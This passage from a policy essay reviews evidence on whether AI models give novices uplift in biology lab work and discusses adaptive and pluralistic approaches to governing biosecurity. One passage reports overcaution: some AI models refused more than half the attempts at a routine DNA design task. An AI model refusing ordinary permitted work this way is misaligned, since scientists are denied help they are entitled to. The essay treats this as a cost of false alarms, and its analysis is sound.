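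On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. This makes it hard for a regulator to decide how to test a model. Testing it alone measures help that most users would not get from it, but testing it with novices also measures the novices' skill, which may improve.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that usually detect dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

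Participants were given a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

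Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

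Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a bit more than a doubling of the chance of success. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

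### What nine successes can support

Nine successes are too few to show whether the two groups differed. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial does not show that the models were safe. It tested novices, who had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. A trained biologist might have gained more from the same models, or less. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

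The trial does not show that the models were dangerous either. Getting further through a procedure matters only if people eventually finish it, and the trial ended too early to tell whether they would have. The researchers also removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people do each task separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

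The trial does show that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in two months, and that an uplift much above 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. This surprised people who had looked mainly at written tests. A group of subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

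The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the result and saw one another's predictions. The forecasters also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. These are opinions, but they show that even people who take uplift seriously do not expect risk to rise in proportion to it.

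### Results that age in months

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. The closest evidence is a reanalysis of the earlier trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. In its comparison, newer models made the right choice in some cases where the mid-2025 models had been wrong. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial could turn out differently, but nobody has yet tested whether beginners would succeed with the better advice.

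In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, Anthropic reports an on-screen trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on virology planning with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. The trial addresses a gap left by Hong and colleagues, who studied only novices, but it did not test laboratory work.

New trials are slow to arrive because they take longer than companies' release schedules allow. According to one of the trial's organisers, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), four people spent more than a year on the work, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million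 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known set of biology questions.

The organiser proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean. For example, if a model that scored 50% on a quicker test produced no laboratory uplift in the spring trial, a company could interpret a similar score in the summer with more confidence. When models scored below experts on written tests, a company could use those scores alone to argue that the models added little. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not show whether a model is dangerous or only knowledgeable.

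### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement about these results concerns tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. If this skill is hard to acquire, a beginner still cannot do the work even with a chatbot that can supply everything in print.

Several things in the trial support this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

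Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They write for SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation, and draw on their combined laboratory experience, which they put at about 60 years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so security experts who count on inexperience to prevent misuse are relying on a weak defence.

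The trial gives their argument some unexpected support. Growing cells is supposed to be a tacit skill, yet more than half of the beginners without AI learned it in a few weeks. Many more got stuck on assembling DNA, where the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. That is mostly a failure of information, which better models can correct. Tacit skill probably still explains some of the failures, especially in producing the virus, but the trial's design makes it impossible to tell how many.

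Automation could matter more than better advice, because a robot follows instructions and handles materials steadily. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, an AI-controlled robot that grew cells about as well as people do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, but notes that people built this one, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired some of its faults. It also worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells in culture or animals. The skill had moved from the user to the staff, which helps an outsider only if the staff will run the experiment. The laboratory's rules for accepting work therefore matter more than its customers' manual skill.

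SecureBio's researchers helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench, the study by Zhang and colleagues, and both essays challenging the tacit-knowledge barrier. A good deal of the evidence for high capability therefore comes from one organisation. This is no reason to dismiss the work, but replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### What virologists wanted to see

Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed interviews held from May to July 2024 with 20 scientists, 19 of them academic virologists. Many doubted that AI then performed well in their own research, and they often described wrong or incomplete answers they had received. They were even more doubtful that chatbots could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan. Some asked why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, when scientists cannot routinely do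 it themselves.

These interviews took place before the release of the models that outscored virologists on the troubleshooting test, so the interviewees' judgments of AI performance are out of date. Walsh and Gronvall found that the virologists expected their views to change as the technology did. The sample is also limited, since only 21 of the 84 people the researchers approached took part, and most of them did not know the usual methods of testing AI for danger.

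Their standard of proof has lasted better. When asked what would convince them that an AI tool could design a novel pathogen, most wanted data from laboratory experiments, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. They also complained that nobody had clearly defined "novel pathogen", and without a clear definition a test cannot settle whether a model can design one.

### Designs that nobody can safely test

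Greenbaum explains that models can generate and improve biological sequences far faster than anyone can assess them, a problem that a paper by Wang and colleagues calls the "evaluation bottleneck". Nobody may know what a new sequence does until a laboratory has made it and tested it in a cell. It is reasonable to demand such proof for a vaccine or an enzyme, but obtaining it for a dangerous design may mean making the dangerous thing.

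Work on viruses that infect only bacteria shows a large gap between designing a genome and producing a working virus. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute made and tested 285 AI-designed virus genomes, and 16 worked. A prediction that every design would fail would have been 94% accurate but missed the results that mattered. The researchers could test the designs safely because these viruses cannot infect people. With a human virus, each test would risk creating a new pathogen, so it would be hard to justify running 285 tests to measure the model's capability.

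Testers therefore use harmless tasks as substitutes. Hong and colleagues had novices make a harmless virus, and Liu and colleagues used standard DNA assembly. A substitute works if skill at the harmless task carries over to the harmful one, but proving that it does would require the experiment that testers want to avoid. This means some uncertainty will always remain in any capability rule for new designs. The uncertainty is smaller for known pathogens, because scientists already know what these do and a tester can ask whether a model would help someone obtain one.

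### False alarms and missed capabilities

Since no test is certain, a regulator will sometimes restrict a harmless model and sometimes clear a dangerous one. A false alarm mostly harms scientists and, later, the patients who wait longer for treatments, though the developer may also lose customers or delay a release. Some of this harm is already visible in ABC-Bench, where three of Anthropic's models refused more than half of the attempts at the DNA design task, although ordinary laboratories use the technique every day. Walsh and Gronvall warn that judging a tool only by how someone could theoretically misuse it may exaggerate the risk, and they recommend looking at how well it performs and how people actually use it.

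A missed capability could do far more harm than a false alarm, and the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, including people in countries where the developer has no customers. Unless the law made the developer liable, it would bear only a small share of the losses. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to avoid false alarms than the public does, which is an argument against letting it choose both the test and the pass mark.

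The size of the possible harm also affects how much proof a regulator should ask for. Suppose a needless restriction would cost $10 million in delayed research and a missed capability would cause $10 billion in damage. Restricting the model would then be worthwhile if the chance of that damage were above one in a thousand. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. In scientific trials, by contrast, researchers usually report an effect only when chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time, and they accept a much higher risk of missing a real effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds.

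A regulator reading such a trial should therefore focus less on whether the result was significant than on the top of the interval, and ask whether an uplift of 2.6 times would be tolerable. The answer also depends on whether the release can be undone. The organiser writing for METR would let companies release a model between trials only where they could tighten its safeguards later. Companies can do this when the model runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

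Safeguards take months to build, so the same organiser advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed, and to use the time to reduce wrongful refusals. A false alarm would then do less harm, which would make it easier to act on incomplete evidence.

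## Governing adaptively

Evidence about what a model can do is incomplete when officials first need it, and may be out of date within a year. Rules based on such evidence will contain mistakes, which adaptive governance is meant to find and correct.

### Planned revision

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, a study of US environmental, health and safety law, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" only when the government commits beforehand to re-examine a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination.

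Governing adaptively requires four things. Suppose a government requires developers to restrict any biological model that scores above 60 on some test. The government would have to state a question for a later review, such as whether models that score below 60 give novices real help in a laboratory. It would also have to pay someone to collect the data, set a date for the review, and give an official the authority to change the threshold. Reviewers without data could only repeat the original guess, and their report would change nothing if no official had the authority to act on it.

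McCray and colleagues found two failures in US government, which they call "changing without learning" and "learning without changing". The road safety agency is an example of the second. It published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but staff could not name a case where it had used any of these studies to adjust a rule.

Governments also change rules in other ways that resemble adaptive governance. The most common is to amend them ad hoc after a visible failure, as when the United States wrote its policy on dual-use research after the dispute over bird flu. The amendment may be good, but its timing and content depend on the scandal.

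Another approach is to word rules flexibly. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the International Risk Governance Council's report on a conference it held in London, gives the example of Britain's general rule against cycling without due care, which people can interpret differently as habits and technology change. British officials likewise allowed trials of driverless cars by reinterpreting existing regulations, some of them over 150 years old. Flexible wording is convenient, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for new facts.

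Deregulation can also be mistaken for adaptation. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave US agencies 90 days to review their rules and remove the burdensome ones, which set the direction of change before anyone had looked at the evidence. A planned review must be able to tighten a rule as well as loosen it.

### Five programmes out of 32

Planned adaptation is rare. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 US initiatives that had promised to revisit existing rules, and only five met their definition of planned adaptation. They excluded over half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened, or because it had changed nothing of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The search was informal and covered only the United States, so it may have missed some programmes.

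The most developed of the five deals with air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists first summarise all the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after this check. The reviews have led to both stricter and looser limits.

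For airborne particles, Congress also funded research on questions that the coming reviews would have to answer. Early rules had targeted visible smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to illness, the EPA changed what it measured, first to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. The reviews therefore led the agency to redefine the problem as well as adjust the limit. But they ran late, and some began only after opponents sued.

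The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident, rather than waiting for a fixed review date. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator and others of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

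In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. Where McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, the pressure to create it had come from outside the agency, usually from Congress. Agencies were understandably reluctant, because re-examining old rules costs money that they would rather spend on new ones, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak.

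An agency may also call its plans adaptive without adapting them in practice. IRGC's summary of a talk by Robert Lempert, a decision scientist at RAND, says that US water-quality rules come from a careful adaptive process that seldom changes the standards. The summary concludes that "adaptive" plans "rarely stretch beyond branding into practice".

### Governance as an experiment

Biosecurity officials have tried many new policies but have seldom found out which ones worked. Evans, Beal and colleagues propose treating each policy as an experiment (*Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, 2020). Its designers would write down what they assume about scientists, authorities and threats, and turn these assumptions into a hypothesis. They would decide at the start what to measure, then revise the policy and share the results with others trying something similar.

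The main example is iGEM, an annual competition in which about 6,000 students and members of community laboratories engineer organisms. Each year its organisers predict how a change in the safety rules will affect the teams, and afterwards they review the cases that tested the system or slipped through it. They found that checking teams' DNA sequences against known pathogens raised false alarms and missed worrying work that involved no known pathogen, so they began to screen for what a sequence does.

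In 2016 a student team said it was developing a gene drive, a genetic change engineered to spread through a wild population. The organisers worked with experts to determine what the team had actually achieved, wrote one of the first policies on gene drives, and presented the lessons at a workshop the next year.

iGEM has advantages that a government lacks. It runs the whole competition, can change the rules every year and sees hundreds of projects. Its reviews show that the organisers found errors in their screening, which is useful, but not that the changes prevented any misuse. Evans and another co-author, Megan Palmer of Stanford University, had also helped to write an earlier account of the iGEM programme, so an outside evaluation would carry more weight.

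About a decade before the article, the FBI's biological countermeasures unit began building friendly relations with universities, companies and amateur biologists, on the theory that a dispersed science needs collaborative security. Evans and colleagues think this may have been a good idea, but the FBI set no measures of success and so missed an opportunity to learn how well it worked. It could, for example, have collected structured feedback from community laboratories and compared the practices of its field offices.

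They found the same gap in the US policies on dual-use research. Official reviews had only just started by 2020, although scientists and others had been asking for them for years. They concluded that nobody had the means to learn systematically from biosecurity policies. Palmer separately called that year for an evidence base on what works.

The comparison with an experiment has limits, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Scientists can let an experiment fail, but nobody can design a security policy to fail catastrophically, and many people besides its designers affect how a policy turns out. Control groups are also hard to arrange. IRGC's report includes a suggestion that the 50 US states could try different policies and compare results. This would work better for tax breaks than for rules on pandemic pathogens, because an outbreak in the state with the weakest rules would spread to the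 others.

### An international version in four stages

*Towards Good Governance on Dual-Use Biotechnology for Global Sustainable Development* (2021), by researchers at Tianjin and Zhejiang universities in China, applies a similar idea to whole countries. It draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed in 2008 from European Union practice. The researchers reject relying only on self-regulation, because outsiders cannot see what scientists are doing. They also reject relying only on regulation from above, because governments cannot predict how people will misuse a technology.

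Their model has four stages:

1. Countries agree on broad principles and leave the details open. The researchers suggest communication about risk, transparent supervision of research, and education in responsible science.
2. Each country applies the principles in its own way. It might rely on codes of conduct while a technology is young and add binding law as industry takes it up.
3. An international body compares what the countries have done. The researchers want a scientific committee under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, to share information and assess new risks.
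4. The countries revise the principles in the light of that comparison, and the cycle starts again.

Comparing countries' approaches would make this more than a loose agreement. If one country required a review before each risky experiment and another relied on training, the committee could ask which approach had caught more problems. For this to work, countries would have to report their failures, and they have obvious reasons not to. Sabel and David Victor, who applied the theory to global agreements, recommend a "penalty default", an outcome that participants dislike enough to keep cooperating to avoid it. The Chinese researchers mention the idea but do not say what the penalty would be in biotechnology. They also set no timetable for the revision.

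### If-then triggers

A review every five years would be too slow for AI models that improve within months. In their 2025 study of AI in the life sciences, the National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy, in which a review starts after an observable event rather than on a set date. They want the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to monitor biological data and the models trained on them.

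A model cannot learn a relationship that its training data do not contain, so the data must exist before the capability does. AlphaFold, for instance, depended on a public collection of about 200,000 protein structures. A large new dataset can therefore be an early sign of a capability, before anyone has built the model. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, for example, officials should test whether models can predict or design such traits.

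Luhachack and colleagues extended the strategy in 2026 with a table of seven observable developments, each with questions to ask and measures to take. One row concerns models that predict a microbe's traits from its genome. For example, a food company might train such a model to find better yoghurt cultures, and the model might prove accurate for many kinds of bacteria.

| Step | What the row contains | What someone must still decide |
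|---|---|---|
| If this appears | Strong prediction of traits from genomes, across diverse organisms or conditions | How accurate "strong" is, and who keeps watch |
| Then evaluate | Whether the predictions cover only benign traits or extend to virulence, transmissibility, host range, immune escape or resistance | Which tests to run, and what score is worrying |
| Then implement | Testing in a closed computing environment, controlled access to the test material, a review of the dataset, and a weighing of benefits and risks before broad release | Who can delay the release, and for how long |

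The company's success with yoghurt would prompt evaluators to test whether the model also predicts, say, which bacteria resist antibiotics, but would not itself trigger any restrictions. If the model does not predict this, the company could release it as planned, so ordinary research would face only a test. If it does, the company would review the training data and weigh the benefits against the risks before a broad release.

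The right-hand column contains most of the difficult decisions. For example, one of the National Academies' triggers is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to multiply. Later in 2025, researchers described the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, about 6% of which worked. Officials could disagree about whether a model that designs such viruses does so predictably, and whether a virus harmless to people should count. Since this trigger calls only for a risk assessment, a false alarm would do little harm and officials could treat a doubtful case as a yes, but the same vagueness would be a serious fault in a trigger that banned something.

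The National Academies explain that monitoring new datasets can show when testing is justified but seldom exactly what to withhold, because nobody can reliably identify in advance which data points would give a model dangerous capabilities. Private owners also do not have to deposit their data in national repositories, so officials might never learn that a company had collected the dataset they were watching for.

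Experts at a workshop in Paris in February 2025 nevertheless favoured this kind of trigger. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that they preferred specific, measurable indicators to broad scenarios, because officials can act on an indicator even when they cannot calculate the full risk. The argument is reasonable, but the workshop gathered opinions and did not test any triggers.

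### The argument and its premises

Benjamin Trump, Cummings and colleagues make the fullest recent case for adaptive governance in *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (2026). They begin with the Collingridge dilemma and argue that AI worsens it by shortening the time for deliberation. They add that strict early rules may block new medicines or drive research to countries with fewer safeguards.

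One proposal would combine binding "hard law" with "soft law", such as voluntary standards and codes of conduct, which organisations can revise more quickly. Governments would also put more effort into detection, such as scanning publications and patents for early signs of misuse, and into delay, such as phased releases and temporary moratoriums that leave time to assess a risk. The system would be modular, so that officials could replace one part without rewriting the rest.

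Trump and colleagues go further and claim that soft law manages new biotechnology risks more effectively than hard law. Their case for this is weaker than their case that soft law is faster. They cite earlier papers, some of them their own, and describe voluntary schemes that they consider successful, but they do not compare outcomes under the two kinds of law. They also concede that soft law is weak on enforcement and democratic legitimacy.

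Put more formally, the argument for building revision into a rule needs four premises:

- Officials do not know some important facts when they first write the rule.
- They can learn some of those facts while the rule is in force, early enough to act on them.
- Whoever controls the rule will change it in the direction that the evidence points.
- The improvement is worth the disruption.

Almost everyone accepts that officials start out ignorant. Trump and colleagues observe that optimists and pessimists about AI in biology agree on this. McCray and colleagues add that a scheduled review creates a demand for evidence, which is a reason to think officials can learn. If everyone regards a decision as permanent, funders have little reason to pay for research on whether it was right. But the remaining premises face serious objections when the harm is a pandemic.

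### Thirty quiet years

Officials most want to know whether a rule prevents catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare to provide the answer. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has the same probability, p, every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of N years without one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest annual probability that is still plausible after N years without a disaster. The result is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

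Thirty years without a disaster can rule out an annual risk above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is still consistent with a risk just under 10%, which would produce almost three disasters in a typical 30 years. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster.

It is even harder to tell whether a new rule has helped. A hypothetical rule might either cut the annual risk from 2% to 1% or do nothing. Ten years without an incident would have a 90% chance of occurring if the rule worked and an 82% chance if it did not. An official who started out 50% confident that the rule worked should end the decade only about 53% confident. The technology would also have changed by then, so even this weak evidence would be about a risk that no longer existed in the same form.

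This weakens the comparison with air pollution, where researchers could study illness in large populations. It also makes it especially tempting for a reviewer to mistake a decade without incidents for evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary, although such a decade would probably occur with or without them.

### Near misses and early signs

One reply is to count near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not, such as a torn glove that a worker notices in time. Suppose the laboratories in a country normally report 20 near misses a year and the number falls to 10 after a new rule. If the true rate had stayed at 20, a count of 10 or fewer would occur by chance in about one year in a hundred, so officials could learn something within a year or two. The US transport safety board studies near misses for a similar reason, and Evans and colleagues want biosecurity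 organisations to share theirs quickly.

The count depends on how consistently laboratories report. A fall from 20 to 10 might mean that laboratories had become safer or that their staff were reporting less. The US system for monitoring drugs after approval long had this weakness, because it relied on busy doctors to suspect that a prescription had caused harm and then to report it. Laboratories also have reputations and commercial secrets to protect. A published account of a security gap might help someone exploit it, though Evans and colleagues think that discussing procedures is less risky for institutions than discussing specific cases.

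Near misses reveal more about accidents than about deliberate misuse. People who try and fail to make a weapon do not report it, and they may change their methods when the rules change. For misuse, officials have to rely more on leading indicators, which are measurable signs that a danger is growing.

IRGC's report describes how planners in the Dutch flood programme choose a "signal standard" in advance. When monitoring shows that conditions have reached it, work begins on the next measure, such as preparing to strengthen a levee, without waiting for a flood. The planners review the standards every 12 years, but they still find it difficult to tell a real signal from noise.

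If-then triggers follow the same plan but rest on much less knowledge. Engineers understand fairly well how water levels relate to flooding, but nobody has established how a model's score relates to the chance of an outbreak. Luhachack and colleagues say their examples "do not establish validated thresholds or prescribe specific decisions". They concede that the table depends on which indicators people can observe and how they interpret them, and they list a trial of such a system in a real biosecurity setting as future research. An official could reasonably use the table now to decide what to test, but should not treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

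### Harm that nobody can undo

Adaptive governance relies partly on learning from mistakes, so the mistakes have to be survivable. Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency told IRGC's conference that regulators can generally recall an ordinary medicine but may not be able to recall some newer treatments. They may also be unable to recall a gene drive in the wild, a published method or a downloaded AI model, even if better evidence later shows that they should.

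Regulators can partly address this by granting permission in stages. Eichler's agency has experimented with approving a drug first for the patients who need it most and widening the approval as evidence comes in. Kenneth Oye, one of McCray's co-authors, outlined a similar approach to synthetic biology at the conference. Governments would fund research on risks and benefits beforehand, begin with the applications that look most favourable, observe the results and then adjust. A developer could likewise offer a biological AI model to a few known laboratories before considering a public release.

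Gradual approval does not make the last step reversible. It also works badly where even a small trial could start a pandemic, and some critics conclude that such work needs a fixed ban instead. At a minimum, officials should probably start with a restriction, as the scientists at Asilomar did, when they could lift it later but could not undo a permission. Evans and colleagues argue that the severity of the harm is a reason to experiment, because many assumptions should be tested before a catastrophe occurs. Their argument is persuasive for training and reporting systems, which officials can test safely, but less persuasive for permission to do the dangerous work itself.

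### Which way a rule moves

Officials who can tighten a rule can also loosen it, and they may decide for reasons other than the evidence. Companies can loosen their own rules most easily. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In public regulation, McCray and colleagues speculate that campaign groups fear repeated reviews because regulated firms can better afford to contest the same issue each time.

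Oye told IRGC's conference that firms expect revisions only to make rules stricter, while regulators worry that admitting uncertainty will encourage demands for deregulation. Both sides may therefore prefer keeping a rule they dislike to a review that could make it worse for them, which helps explain why planned adaptation is so rare.

Separating the scientists who assess the evidence from the officials who decide gives some protection, because an official who ignores a published assessment has to do so openly. It also matters what happens when the government fails to act. IRGC's report recommends sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the government renews it, as a way to remove outdated burdens. But a sunset clause on a restriction on dangerous research would let the restriction lapse whenever the government was too distracted or deadlocked to renew it. If permissions expired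 instead, inaction would tighten control. For example, a laboratory whose licence for a risky line of work ran out after three years would have to stop that work unless someone made the case for continuing.

A rule that tightens by default penalises scientists when officials are late. The EPA has often missed its five-year deadlines, and if a biosecurity agency were as slow, laboratories could lose licences without having done anything wrong. Such rules therefore suit a few especially dangerous activities better than all of biology.

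### The cost of changing rules

Every change to a rule requires new training and paperwork, and sometimes new equipment. A university group halfway through a three-year project may have to redesign it or seek approval again. Frequent changes also make a rule harder to enforce, because people have less reason to comply with a rule that may soon disappear. McCray and colleagues accept that stability has value, and suggest reserving planned adaptation for areas where the uncertainties are large or the stakes very high.

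Leaving a rule unchanged can also be wasteful. IRGC's report describes how regulators began requiring manufacturers to use extra metal in cast parts because nobody fully understood casting. Engineers understand it well now, but the requirement remains. A restriction on a harmless kind of biological model could last just as long if nobody had the job of reconsidering it.

Fixed review dates reduce the disruption. If a laboratory knows that its government will revise the rules only every third January, it can plan projects and budgets around that date. But several generations of AI models may appear between reviews. A government could keep general duties stable, such as testing a model before release, and let an expert body update the tests whenever a trigger occurs. The modular design that Trump and colleagues recommend would allow this. Most laboratories would then face few changes, even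 though developers would face them often.

Luhachack and colleagues leave open who will pay for the reviews, and how to find the time to update tests and the technical capacity to audit models. One of the five programmes that McCray and colleagues found sets recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients. It once reviewed its standards about every five years, but after its core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, it could review a nutrient only when enough sponsors came forward.

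## Many values and many overseers

A scheduled review can correct a rule only if the reviewers ask the right questions. A panel of virologists might check whether a rule has reduced laboratory infections but never ask whether it has driven research abroad or whether people living near laboratories accept the remaining risk. Supporters of pluralistic governance want a wider range of people to frame the questions and, usually, more than one institution to act on the answers.

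### Three things called pluralism

"Pluralistic governance" covers at least three arrangements. People with different values and kinds of knowledge may help define the problem. Several institutions may each have authority to make decisions, which political scientists call polycentric governance. Or a government may combine instruments such as laws, conditions on research grants, professional codes and training.

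Governance can include many values, many authorities or many instruments without including the other two. A ministry might hear from virologists, farmers, patients and religious leaders about a new kind of experiment, then pass a single law and enforce it alone. It would have considered many values but used one authority and one instrument. Ten countries could each have an independent regulator, but all ten regulators might be staffed by virologists with the same training and enforce the same kind of law. An agency that consulted nobody could still use a law, grant conditions and a voluntary code together.

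The literature review *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) discusses four styles of governance. Command-and-control relies on hard law and stewardship on soft law. In bottom-up governance, scientists and laboratories write their own codes, while laissez-faire governance leaves most decisions to industry. Of the 169 peer-reviewed papers in the review, 114 came from science and engineering journals and only nine from social science and humanities journals. The search terms may explain some of the imbalance, but a government could still adopt all four styles from this literature with very little input from historians or ethicists.

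### Advice that shows disagreement

Governments usually want a scientific committee to give them one answer. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher who has sat on such committees, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that a single answer is misleading when knowledge is incomplete.

Stirling separates four conditions that officials tend to treat alike. Under risk, experts know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities, as with road accidents. Under uncertainty, in the economist Frank Knight's sense, they cannot estimate those probabilities reliably. Under ambiguity, they disagree about which options, benefits or harms to consider. Under ignorance, they have not yet thought of the outcome that will matter. For example, seemingly harmless industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer before any official assessment listed this as a possibility, and the early warnings came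 from dissenters.

Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", except in the case of ordinary risk. Such advice sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, with the assumptions and values behind each. Suppose a minister asks whether a company should publish a biological AI model. The advisers could give two assessments instead of agreeing on "moderate risk": publication would add little danger if users still needed their own laboratory skills, but much more if automated laboratories accepted work from strangers. The minister would then know that the answer depends partly on how those laboratories check their customers, which a government can regulate.

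Stirling's best evidence is his comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, but their results differed by several orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. This shows convincingly that a single authoritative study can hide a great deal of disagreement.

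The evidence that officials decide better with plural advice is thinner and comes largely from Stirling's own experience. In 1999 he and colleagues mapped how leading advisers' views on genetically modified (GM) crops depended on how each framed the problem. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. In 2003 a British scientific review of GM crops also published its disagreements. Stirling found that critics and supporters worked together more easily because neither side had to win, though the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010 nobody had repeated the exercise.

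An official who receives several answers may pick the most convenient one. Stirling replies that a single "definitive" answer is even easier to manipulate, and that an official who picks from a published range has to reveal which assumptions support the choice. He accepts that politics will still influence the decision.

Biosecurity researchers often seek agreement. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, 13 experts completed two rounds of surveys and attended two workshops. The researchers expected conflicting views, so they accepted a "tendential consensus", a shared view that fell short of unanimity. This is a reasonable way to produce recommendations, but if Stirling is right, a minister also needs to know why some experts disagreed.

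### The questions Asilomar left out

People remember the 1975 Asilomar meeting in three competing ways, according to Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning of its fiftieth-anniversary summit. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

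Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha develop a version of the last view in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing. They argue that the scientists at Asilomar reduced the problem to the risk they understood best, the accidental escape of an engineered organism, which made containment look like a complete answer. The agenda excluded ethics and deliberate misuse. The participants did not discuss the intentional release of engineered organisms, because they thought they could not reliably assess the risks, and they did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. Most of the speakers were American, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

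Jasanoff and colleagues think the public later reopened nearly all the excluded questions during the long conflict over GM crops, which involved boycotts, lawsuits and destroyed field trials. In a later essay, *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) says scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

The record supports their claim that the agenda was narrow. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, says Americans argued in the early 1970s about whether anyone should alter human nature. Between about 1975 and 1977, the debate shifted to escaped microbes, regulation and the public's role. Shortly before the meeting, a Wisconsin man named Kenneth Quade wrote to remind its organiser, Paul Berg, that scientists had earlier urged the public to discuss the moral and political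 implications.

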